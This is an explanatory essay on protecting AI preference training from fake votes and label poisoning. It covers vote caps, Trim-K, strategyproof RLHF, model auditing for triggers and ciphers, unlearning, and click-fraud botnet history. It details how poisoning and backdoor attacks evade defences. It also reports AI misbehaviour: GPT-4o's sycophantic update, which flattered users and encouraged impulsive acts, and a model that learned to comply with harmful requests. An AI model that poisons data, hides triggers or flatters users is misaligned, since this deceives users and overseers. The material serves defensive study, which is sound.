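Once payment depends on an outcome, people will fake that outcome. Daswani, Mysen and colleagues note in *Online Advertising Fraud* (2008) that criminals commit fraud with form submissions, downloads and purchases as well as clicks, because these actions often lead to payments too. Tuzhilin warned that someone could put a product in a shopping basket just to make a click look valid. A purchase is harder to fake than a full basket because it costs money, but a buyer can return the product after a publisher has collected a commission. Waiting until the return period ends would prevent this, but the data would arrive even later.

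In feedback, the easiest outcomes to fake are the ones the user controls. If a developer rewards edits that stay in a user's code, an attacker could accept an edit that installs a particular package and leave it in a project that nobody uses. Tests that the developer writes and runs on its own computers are much harder to fake, but a user who supplies the tests may write them to pass anything. Fact checks also depend on their sources. If the developer checks a claim about brand B by searching the web, the seller can publish a dozen pages that repeat the claim, so the developer should count independent sources instead of pages.

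## Limiting what any set of labels can do in training

Some fake votes will pass every check. A developer can reduce the damage by limiting how much the labels from any one account, group or subject can change the model, whether or not those labels are honest.

### Caps on accounts, groups and subjects

Take the 300 honest users who prefer headphone A to B by 180 to 120. If B's seller votes for B ten times from each of 30 accounts, B has 420 of the 600 votes, or 70%. If the developer counts at most one vote per account on each subject, B has 150 of 330, or 45%, and A stays ahead.

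The seller could respond by opening 60 accounts and voting once from each, which would give B half the votes. Suppose the developer notices that these accounts share a block of phone numbers, but this evidence is too weak to justify discarding their votes. The developer can still act on it by capping the whole group at ten votes, which leaves B with 130 of 310, or 42%. Under the same rule, a class of 30 students that looked equally suspicious would keep ten votes instead of losing them all.

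A cap on the total number of votes about headphones would stop the fake votes from affecting answers on other subjects, but it would do little to protect answers about headphones. If the seller adds 3,000 fake votes to the 300 honest ones and the developer keeps a random 300, only about 27 of those will be honest.

Limiting how fast B's share can change works better. The developer could cap the change at five percentage points a month unless somebody reviews the votes. The 60 fake votes that would have raised B from 40% to 50% would then raise it only to 45%. The seller could gain the other five points the next month, but the developer would have a month to investigate. Honest news about a faulty headphone would also reach the model late.

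### Several labels for one comparison

Wu and colleagues recommend having many people each label only a small part of the data. They also recommend collecting many labels for each comparison and keeping the majority's choice, which is rarely done for preference datasets.

Majority voting works well when honest people agree. Suppose one label in ten comes from a bribed contractor who always votes for B. The table gives the chance that the developer records A as the winner.

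| Honest annotators who prefer A | One label, no bribery | One label, with bribery | Majority of three, no bribery | Majority of three, with bribery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 97% |
| 84% | 84% | 76% | 93% | 85% |
| 60% | 60% | 54% | 65% | 56% |

When all honest annotators prefer A, majority voting reduces the effect of bribery from ten percentage points to three. When 84% prefer A, which would match how often OpenAI's contractors agreed, A loses about eight points to bribery with or without majority voting. When only 60% prefer A, majority voting makes the effect worse, because honest disagreement leaves many comparisons close enough for one bribed vote to change the result.

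The developer can avoid the amplification by training on all three labels instead of only the majority's choice, but the bribed contractors then still have a tenth of the influence. Either way, 10,000 labels a month would cover only about 3,300 comparisons. Getting several votes on the same comparison is harder with ordinary users, since nobody else has seen the same conversation.

### Giving trusted labels more weight

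Fern's contractors label about 20 headphone comparisons a month. To give those labels as much influence as 300 public votes, the developer would have to count each one 15 times. If the contractors split 12 to 8 in favour of A, that adds 180 votes for A and 120 for B. The seller's 60 fake votes have tied the public vote at 180 each, but A still leads by 360 to 300 overall.

The heavy weight also makes contractors more attractive to bribe. Changing two of the 20 labels from A to B would erase A's lead, which is as much as the seller achieved with 60 public votes. A's lead could also easily disappear by chance. Ordering a few hundred extra contractor labels on headphones when the public vote changes suddenly is safer, because each label then needs little extra weight.

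### Why outlier filters miss reversed labels

Wu and colleagues tested several existing defences against their attack, in which somebody reverses labels to promote or demote one response. They tried three of them on the language-model data:

- **Spectral outlier removal** turns each comparison into a list of numbers, finds the main directions in which the data vary, and removes comparisons that lie unusually far out.
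- **High-loss removal** trains a reward model, removes the labels that the model considers least likely, and trains again. The researchers removed 1.5 times as many labels as the attacker had reversed, a number that a real developer would not know.
- **ALIBI** randomises the labels and then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the originals. It draws on differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting how much any one record can affect a result.

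None of the defenses had a significant effect in the language-model test, where the attacker had reversed only 0.3% of the labels. ALIBI did better on Amazon product reviews. With 10% of the labels reversed, it lowered the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and that of demotion attacks to about 40%. It also helped with two of three simulated robots and, to a limited extent, with video games.

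A simpler reward model gave some protection too. On the product reviews, the attacker had to reverse 10% of the labels to succeed every time against a linear model, compared with 5% against a neural network. Without an attack, the linear model was almost as accurate (91.5% versus 92.3%). Developers of language models can't easily switch to a simpler model, because they need large networks to judge text.

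Outlier filters struggle to catch reversed labels because both responses are unchanged and the reversed label may express a reasonable preference. Removing the examples with the highest loss can even help the attacker. Suppose a dataset contains 100 near-copies of one comparison and the attacker reverses 90 of them. A reward model trained before filtering will learn to give the false choice a probability of about 90%. Each false label then has a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, while each of the ten honest labels has a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, so the filter would remove the honest labels first.

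A developer cannot rely on a reward model's accuracy to reveal how many false labels remain. In a test described in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers randomly swapped labels in a public Anthropic dataset and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was a better warning sign, since it shrank steadily as the share of swapped labels rose.

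### Random mistakes and deliberate ones

Many training methods described as "robust" are designed for honest mistakes, which are common. According to *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025), preference datasets may contain more than 20% noisy labels.

Random mistakes weaken a preference without reversing it. If 60% of people prefer A and each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, A still wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%, of the recorded votes. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about DPO, using a simplified model in which random swaps weaken the trained preferences but don't change their direction. An attacker who chooses which labels to reverse can have a much larger effect with far fewer reversals, since reversing 10% of the headphone votes is enough for a tie.

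Noise-robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects for random mistakes. If ε is the share of labels that somebody has swapped, the method replaces the usual loss with

((1 − ε) × loss of the recorded label − ε × loss of the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose ε is 0.3 and, without the formula, a correct label would have a loss of 0.31 and the opposite label a loss of 1.31. The formula gives a correctly recorded label a loss of −0.44 and a swapped one a loss of 2.06. The average loss is 0.7 × (−0.44) + 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.31, the same as if every label were correct.

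Dividing by 1 − 2ε also increases each label's effect on the update. With ε at 0.3, swapping one label shifts the update 2.5 times as far as in ordinary DPO. This does little harm when mistakes are random, because they mostly cancel out. But a campaign's labels all push in the same direction, so the correction amplifies the attack.

Some methods assume that certain comparisons are more error-prone than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that estimates, for each example, the chance that the preference label was swapped. If its description of the mistakes is correct, then with enough data the method finds the same best model as training on clean labels. The guarantee that it learns this description quickly also requires starting from an accurate reward model or language model, which a developer under attack may not have.

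*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) distinguishes methods like these from a second family, which makes no assumption about the cause of the errors and prepares for the worst dataset within some distance of the one the developer collected. This can make the second family too cautious when the data are fine.

### Removing the most influential records

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published Trim-K Robust-DPO, a defence against deliberately reversed labels. It removes the K records whose labels would do the most damage if somebody had reversed them, without trying to find which labels are fake.

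The method relies on the fixed effect of swapping a label in a log-linear model. In such a model, a fixed list of numbers, called features, describes each response, and training adjusts only the weights on those numbers. Let v be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let z be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. The record's contribution to the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is

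−β(1 − σ(z))v.

Swapping the winner and the loser changes the sign of both v and z, so the contribution becomes βσ(z)v. The difference between the two is

βσ(z)v + β(1 − σ(z))v = βv.

The terms containing z cancel, so the effect stays the same throughout training. The size of the shift is s = β × (length of v), which is the same whether the stored label is true or false, because reversing v doesn't change its length. The developer can therefore calculate s for every record before training, without knowing which are fake.

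Trim-K ranks all N records by s and removes the top K, where K is the largest number of reversed labels the developer expects. Let S be the sum of the K removed scores, and let δ be the highest score that remains. Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient after the attack and the trimming differs from the gradient on the full, honest dataset by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term limits the harm from discarding good records. The second limits the harm K reversed labels could still do if trimming removed none of them.

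Suppose 100 of 1,000 records have a score of 1.5, the others have a score of 0.3, and K is 100. Without trimming, an attacker who reversed the labels on the 100 highest-scoring records could shift the gradient by up to S/N, or 0.15. Trimming those records reduces the attacker's maximum shift to 0.03, but removing them could itself shift the gradient by up to 0.18, so the total limit is 0.21.

The proven limit is therefore worse with the defence than without it for any set of scores, since the first term already contains S/N. Trimming can still help in practice, because the removed records often push the model in much the same direction as the rest, and losing them then does much less harm than the limit allows.

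The researchers also propose a softer version, which gives influential records less weight instead of removing them. In their main test, the most influential record kept 9% of its normal weight. Both versions can include an extra penalty for moving the model's weights away from their starting values.

### How well Trim-K works

The main test used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit. A small text model turned each response into 384 numbers, and training adjusted only the weights on them. In each attack, the researchers reversed 30% of the labels. They then measured the distance between the trained model's choices among 100 candidate responses and those of a model trained on honest labels. A distance of 0 means the two models behave identically.

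| Method | No attack | Random labels reversed | Most influential labels reversed | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with the extra penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with the extra penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft version of Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Noise-robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
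| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Noise-robust DPO was the best method against random mistakes but the worst against the targeted attack, where it ended almost four times as far from the honest model as ordinary DPO. A developer who chose it for its performance on random mistakes would have made a targeted attack more effective.

Trim-K did best when the attacker reversed the most influential labels, because it removed every one of them. The remaining distance of 0.018 came from losing 30% of the data. The researchers measured the same distance when they set K to 48,000 and nobody attacked. The soft version's distance without an attack was only 0.007.

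The targeted attack reversed labels to push the model's preferences in the opposite direction from honest training. Trim-K removed only 42% of the reversed labels, and on its own it did slightly worse than no defence. Adding the penalty reduced the distance to 0.118, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130, so most of the benefit came from keeping the model close to its starting point.

WDPO, from the second family of methods, did best against the targeted attack. Its result hardly varied across columns, and even without an attack it was almost as far from the honest model. Its penalty also grows as the weights move away from their starting values, which may explain why the labels had so little effect.

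These attacks were far larger than a headphone seller could manage. Yang and colleagues also tried smaller ones on three datasets, using 6,000 comparisons from each. When they reversed 5% of the labels, Trim-K with the penalty ended at least twice as far from the honest model as ordinary DPO did. The defence beat ordinary DPO on all three datasets only when they reversed 20% or more.

However, the distance is an average over many prompts. A campaign that changed only the answers about headphones would barely affect it, so these tests provide little evidence about whether Trim-K would stop such a campaign. It might not, because two answers that recommend different headphones in similar words will probably have similar features, so their score will be low and Trim-K will keep the comparison. Trim-K would be more likely to remove comparisons between very different responses, such as a refusal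 and a harmful answer, which may be the ones a developer most wants to learn from.

The developer also has to guess K. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the developer discards more good data. In one test, the researchers chose K by comparing the results with a model trained on honest labels, which a real developer would not have. The attack made up 20% of the data, but only 15 of their 36 choices of K were at least that high.

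The guarantee also doesn't cover real language models, because training changes how they represent text, not just the weights on a fixed list of features. The effect of a swap therefore changes during training. A small test on a neural network with only eight hidden units gave encouraging results. Trim-K with the penalty reduced the distance to 0.115, compared with 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.213 for ordinary DPO. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered it further, to 0.106.

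The idea might also work for reward models. Yang and colleagues showed in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that a swap has a similar fixed effect when the reward model is linear.

### Splitting the labels between models

A developer can also limit the effect of each label by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their votes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes one such method. Without using the labels, the developer first trains a model to represent the data, then sorts the records and divides them into groups. The developer then trains one model on each group.

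Suppose Fern's developer trains 50 reward models this way, and 35 score headphone A higher while 15 score B higher. Each reversed label can affect only one model, and the attacker has to switch at least ten models to force a tie. The developer therefore knows that nine reversed labels cannot change the winner, whichever ones the attacker chooses.

This guarantee holds, but it is weak. With 300 votes on headphones, each model would learn from only about six of them. Counting the votes directly would be more robust, since 30 of them would have to be reversed to produce a tie. The method's existing guarantees also apply only to classification, where each item has one correct label, and not to preferences.

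### Making dishonest votes pointless

People can also distort training by exaggerating their own preferences. Suppose a model must recommend one of two pairs of headphones. A scores 0.5 for sound and 0.5 for comfort, while B scores 0.75 for sound and 0 for comfort. One user cares only about sound, and another only about comfort. If both are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the model recommends A. If the first user pretends to dislike comfort as much as the second user likes it, their comfort preferences cancel out. A's total falls to 0.5, so the model recommends B.

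Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used an example with these numbers to show that an existing method rewards dishonesty. They call a method strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else reports. They found that, in the worst case, one dishonest annotator could reduce the trained model's value from nearly the best possible to almost zero.

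Ordinary preference training can create a similar incentive. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that this training often acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how well it does against all the others. Under this rule, a fan of headphone B can help B against A by voting for a poor headphone C over A.

A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. Their proof uses a classic theorem about elections, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. Either can be terrible for most annotators. With 50 contractors, the worst case is 2% of the best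 possible average satisfaction, though this doesn't mean that a typical case would be anywhere near as bad.

The paper therefore proposes a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median weight for each feature. If five annotators give comfort weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 100, the average is 20.2 but the median is 0.3, so the last annotator gains nothing by exaggerating. To allow for errors in its estimates, the method chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights that fit the data.

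The most an annotator can gain by lying is then roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels from each annotator. The loss of average satisfaction is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out factors for how well each person's comparisons cover the possible answers. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term constant while doubling the number of annotators, the developer would need four times as many labels from each. This might suit a small team of contractors, but it is a poor fit for a chatbot with many users who each vote a few times. The proof also assumes that preferences are linear and that the model can adjust every feature independently.

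*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) likewise only limits how much a group can gain by lying. Other researchers have proposed paying annotators in ways that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

A simpler rule is to pick a person at random for each question and give the answer they would choose. If 60% of people prefer A, the model recommends A 60% of the time. Anyone who votes against their own preference only makes the answer they dislike more likely. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that this rule is strategyproof when preferences are linear, and that a single model can achieve or closely approach the same average result. They also show that ordinary RLHF approaches this kind of rule if people always choose the answer they prefer and the training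 questions resemble the ones users later ask.

In practice, a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model would exaggerate the majority, so the guarantee might no longer apply.

The random rule also ignores how strongly people feel. If nine users slightly prefer a headphone that gives the tenth a headache, the model will recommend it nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. But they found that it was limited in four real datasets (kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers), because few people had strong preferences that conflicted with a majority's weak ones.

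None of these rules would stop the headphone seller. They remove the reward for misreporting a preference, but the seller truly wants B to win, so a vote for B is an honest report. They also treat each account as a separate person. If the seller opens six accounts and adds weights for comfort to those from five real people, the seller has a majority and can set the median at any value. Under the random rule, 60 fake accounts among 300 honest users would lower A's share of recommendations from 60% to 50%, just as they would lower its share in an ordinary vote count.

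## Testing the trained model and undoing damage

Some fake votes will still influence training, so the developer has to test each new model and be ready to withdraw it. Tuzhilin noted that Google could later correct its mistakes about clicks by refunding the advertisers.

The harm from a bad model is only partly reversible. Someone who bought headphone B on its advice can usually return it, but insecure code may stay in a company's software for years after the developer replaces the model that wrote it. The best time to catch a problem is therefore before release, when few people outside the developer's company have seen the model's answers.

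### Comparing the new model with the old

The developer can ask the old and new models the same fixed questions and look for the subjects where the answers changed most. Suppose Fern's old model recommends headphone B in 40% of its answers about headphones, and the new one does so in 50%. A model's answers vary at random, so with 100 answers from each model, chance alone would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more about 15% of the time. With 400 answers from each, it would do so only about 0.4% of the time. A developer checking 1,000 subjects would therefore get about 150 false alarms with the smaller sample and about four with the larger one.

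The developer can use a real change to decide which votes to examine before releasing the model. The change doesn't prove there was an attack, because honest users may have come to prefer B.

The test questions should cover subjects where a changed answer is worth a lot of money, and any subject that received unusual votes that month. A seller who wants to change answers about headphones normally has to vote on answers about headphones, so the feedback is a good guide to what to test.

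### Why general tests miss a targeted change

A benchmark of mathematics, coding and science questions will not reveal a change in headphone recommendations, which is why scores barely moved in several of the poisoning experiments. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured how much a tester gains from knowing what to look for. It studied customers who upload harmless-looking examples to a service that trains a model on them. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers only when a request contained a trigger or was written in a cipher.

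An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rated the risk of each trained model from 0 to 10. The researchers ran it 20 times on each of eight attacks and five harmless training jobs. The table shows how often it caught an attack at a 1% false positive rate.

| What the agent could use | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Its own questions to the old and new models | 1.4% |
| A standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
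| The training data | 23.1% |
| All three | 35.6% |
| A full set of tools, including one for adapting the benchmark to a suspected attack | 56.2% |

Asking questions without seeing the data was hardly better than guessing, which would catch 1%. With all its tools, the agent could learn a cipher from the training data and then encode the benchmark's requests with it.

The exact percentages are shaky because only 100 audits were of harmless models, so a 1% false alarm rate means a single false alarm. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with the full set of tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%.

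Even a test for the right kind of behaviour can miss a change in one narrow subject. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining what models have learned, trained models with DPO on a public dataset of about 260,000 comparisons. The average score for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) stayed about the same, but the model started to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. It also began to readily write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The dataset contained a group of comparisons in which such a story was preferred to a refusal.

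Nobody would have thought to test for that, and a developer cannot test every possible trigger. If a trigger could be any two of 10,000 common words in a particular order, there would be 100 million to try on each subject.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes how to look for changes without guessing the subject. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The researchers gave the old and new models 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. They then amplified this difference and added it to the new model's activations as it wrote. When asked for a joke, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about a cake-baking method. With this evidence, an AI agent was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents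 that could only question the models.

This would probably not expose the headphone seller. The models had trained on one narrow subject, and mixing in ordinary text mostly removed the trace. The seller's 60 votes would be a tiny part of Fern's training data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bad model can pass a developer's tests, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did before the company withdrew it. An attack did not cause the flattery.

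The update combined the new reward based on thumbs votes with other changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

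Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' positive response over the testers' doubts.

The user trial was a weak check because it also relied partly on votes, and users who reward flattery in training will probably reward it in a trial too. At least one release check should therefore use evidence that voters cannot influence, such as the opinions of trained testers.

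OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

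The update was therefore in general use for about four days in a product with 500 million weekly users. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Restoring the old model could not undo what users had done as a result.

OpenAI noticed the problem quickly, probably because it affected many kinds of conversation. A change that affected only conversations about headphones would produce far fewer complaints. The company has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials go well. The new tests should catch the same problem but could miss a different one.

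### Tracing a change to its source

Once the developer notices a change, it can look for where the change is most common. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes OpenAI's investigation of its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI then compared training responses with and without goblins or gremlins. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had favoured responses that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

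That investigation led to one reward signal. To find individual labels, a developer can use influence functions, which estimate how a model's error on a small set of trusted comparisons would change if one training record counted slightly more. The formula is

influence = −g(trusted) · H⁻¹ g(record),

where each g is a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would increase the error fastest. H describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction. A positive result means that the record makes the model worse on the trusted comparisons.

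*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether influence functions could detect altered labels in the training data of a reward model built from Llama-3-8B. The researchers altered 6.56% of 15,000 labels to favour longer responses. Influence functions ranked a random altered label above a random unaltered one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For labels altered to favour sycophantic responses, the figure was 71%.

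In the original dataset, reviewers judged that 47 of the 100 labels the method ranked most suspicious were wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. But 38 of the suspicious labels were correct and 15 were ties, so a developer should have people read the flagged records before discarding any.

The method needs trusted comparisons that address the suspected problem. As few as 50 were enough, but when Min, Lee and colleagues took them from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. Fern's developer would first have to notice that the headphone answers had changed, and would then need trusted comparisons about headphones.

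Comparing activations takes less compute. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. During DPO, the model had learned to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, as long as they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

The researchers collected 150 prompts that showed the change. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the old model's response from those for the new model's response, then averaged the differences to get a direction that represented the change. They did the same subtraction for the winning and losing responses in every training record and ranked the records by how closely their directions matched the average. They then altered the data and repeated the DPO training.

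| Change to the 378,000 training records | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked records | 63% |
| Swap the winner and loser in those records | 78% |
| Remove the data from the worst four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Ranking the records cost about $30, compared with $320 to $500 for two alternatives. Removing whole sources worked best, but developers can do this only if they know where each record came from. Ai2 says researchers could trace a similar problem in its models to particular records because it had published the individual responses.

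Nobody had planted the flaw in OLMo 2, and 30,000 records is far more than a small campaign would submit. In a test with a planted flaw, Goodfire added mentions of goblins to some training responses, which led the model to mention them in about half of its answers. Goodfire's tools found the cause and removed the effect. They worked less well on unplanned problems and only partly reduced the model's tendency to invent web links.

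Some attacks leave no obvious records to remove. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing every example. The paper recommends auditing the trained model as well.

### Restoring an old model and retraining

Suppose the headphone seller starts voting in March and Fern's developer notices in June. If each month's model builds on the last, every model since March is suspect. The developer can quickly restore February's model, but this also removes the effect of three months of honest feedback. To recover that effect, the developer would have to retrain February's model on the later records without the seller's votes. The developer would also have to retrain the reward model, or the new model would learn to prefer B again.

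Undoing damage requires keeping old models and recording which data each one learned from. Every feedback record needs a date, a source and a code that identifies the account. The developer also needs to label text that its own models wrote, because bad behavior can spread to other models trained on that text.

The goblins spread this way. OpenAI had reused some of its models' responses as training examples, and many of those for GPT-5.5 contained goblins and gremlins. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the goblin mentions.

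Retraining also fails if the developer misses too many poisoned records. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cites earlier research in which the new model learned the trigger again from the records that nobody had identified. Missing some fake votes does less harm when they carry no trigger. If the seller adds 60 fake votes to 300 honest ones in a month and the developer finds 45 of them, B's share falls from 50% to 43%, close to the honest 40%.

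If the developer cannot tell which headphone votes are fake, it can retrain the model without any headphone votes from March to May. That would remove about 900 honest votes but very little of the total feedback. The retrained model would have February's preferences about headphones and newer preferences about most other subjects.

### Can unlearning remove the effect?

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain records, using much less computing than retraining. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on a small image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. The methods were given every poisoned record and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training. None consistently matched retraining without the poisoned data.

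The simplest method, which continues training on the honest records, worked fairly well against an attack meant to lower the image classifier's general accuracy. Poisoning 1,250 of 50,000 images had lowered it to 69.6%. Further training raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining from scratch. But the same method usually failed against attacks on specific targets, even when the model's general accuracy was good. A developer that checked only general accuracy could wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

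Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect of poisoned records is hard to undo. Poisoned records move a model further than ordinary ones do, so reversing their effect takes more training. They also move it in a direction almost unrelated to what the model learns from honest records, so training on honest records doesn't reverse the change. The researchers found support for both ideas, but only in much simpler models.

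For the same reason, more votes about recipes would probably not undo a campaign of fake votes about headphones. Honest votes about headphones might work better because they oppose the fake ones, but these experiments did not include preference labels.

*MUBox* (2025) also found mixed results on image models, with success varying greatly by the type and setting of the attack. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training away one planted trigger in Llama models sometimes disabled others too, which might help developers who don't know what the trigger is. For instance, removing a trigger based on switching languages also affected one based on changing the case of letters. But the triggers "alice" and "bob" still worked almost every time after the researchers removed triggers of other kinds.

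For now, a developer should treat unlearning as a temporary measure while it retrains, and test the result on the subject of the attack.

### Monthly and continual updates

Tuzhilin explained that if Google's staff found an invalid click before billing, they could choose not to charge for it. Monthly training similarly gives Fern's developer time to run slow tests on one new model and cancel the release if something looks wrong.

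A developer that releases a new model every five hours, as is possible for some coding tools, would release 144 models in a 30-day month. By the time a day-long test of one model finished, four more would have been released. If fake votes gradually raised B's share from 40% to 50% over the month, each release would raise it by only 0.07 percentage points on average. To detect that change as reliably as a ten-point change, the developer would need about eight million answers from each model instead of 400.

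The developer should therefore compare each release with both the previous one and a model from several weeks earlier. Honest users' preferences will also have changed over those weeks, so the developer will have more differences to investigate.

A developer can respond to a bad update without new training. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy by changing its instructions and then restored an old version. Frequent updates let a developer release a corrected model sooner, but a developer can also train continually without releasing every result. If it holds each version for two days, it gives up some speed but has time to test the model and check the latest votes before users see its answers.

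## Keeping up with attackers who adapt

An attacker whose fake votes fail can change them and try again, so a defence that works now may later stop working. Advertising networks have dealt with this problem for more than 20 years, and court records and technical reports describe several of the largest click-fraud operations in detail.

### From repeated clicks to infected computers

Google's three original filters caught only very basic fraud, such as repeated clicks on the same ad. Fraudsters responded by spreading their clicks over more people and computers. Google's *A new case study on botnet-based click fraud* (2007) mentions low-cost workers hired to click on ads all day. Other people joined "pay-to-click" websites, which told members what to click and paid them a tiny share of the proceeds. Limiting clicks from one internet address does little to stop hundreds of people who each use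 their own computer.

Networks also blocked publishers that sent too many bad clicks, but Nagaraja and Shah note that these publishers abandoned their accounts and opened new ones. By June 2007, Granville was warning in *Click Fraud 2007* that the old signs, such as sudden bursts of clicks or anonymous connections from distant countries, no longer exposed most bad clicks.

Clickbot.A, which appeared in 2006, was a botnet (a network of infected computers controlled by a central server) built to stay below detection limits. *The Anatomy of Clickbot.A* (Daswani and Stoppelman) reports that it grew from about 100 computers in mid-May to over 100,000 in mid-June. Each computer requested permission from the server before every click, and the server allowed no more than 20 clicks in total from any one IP address. To avoid dealing with Google directly, the operator set up small fake search engines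 and applied to show ads through second-tier search companies, which passed on part of what Google paid them.

An incident handler at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, first reported the botnet publicly. He could see the operator's control panel because it had no password. Google then marked every click that fitted the botnet's pattern as invalid. Daswani and Stoppelman estimate that the clicks on Google's ads were worth at most

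100,000 computers × 20 clicks × 0.1 × 0.5 × $0.50 = $50,000,

where 0.1 is the chance that a click led to a page with Google ads and 0.5 is the chance that the software then clicked on one. That is 50 cents per computer, so staying hidden was expensive. But infected computers later became very cheap to rent. Nagaraja and Shah calculate that an attacker who earns half a cent per click can cover the costs with three to five clicks a day from each machine.

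ZeroAccess, a much larger botnet, had infected an estimated 1.9 million computers by August 2013. *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014) describes two methods it used. One program opened a hidden browser window and clicked on ads. Another waited until the computer's owner searched for something and clicked on a result, then sent the owner to a related ad instead. Because the second method delivered real people who were interested in the subject and might buy something, it undermined the practice of paying less for clicks from sites that produce few sales.

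Pearce and colleagues estimate that ZeroAccess produced about a million fake clicks a day and cost advertisers around $100,000 a day, though they warn that this is a rough figure.

### Data centres disguised as homes

Many networks distrusted traffic from data centres, since few people browse the web from one. Methbot, which ran from September 2014 to December 2016, got round this check. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, Aleksandr Zhukov rented more than 2,000 servers and leased over 765,000 internet addresses, which he registered in the names of American internet providers so that the servers appeared to be home computers.

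Methbot mostly faked views of video ads. Its software simulated mouse movements, paused videos halfway, got past CAPTCHAs and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. The operators had studied the networks' verification processes beforehand, according to Engadget's *Large-scale ad fraud ring is stealing millions of dollars a day* (2016).
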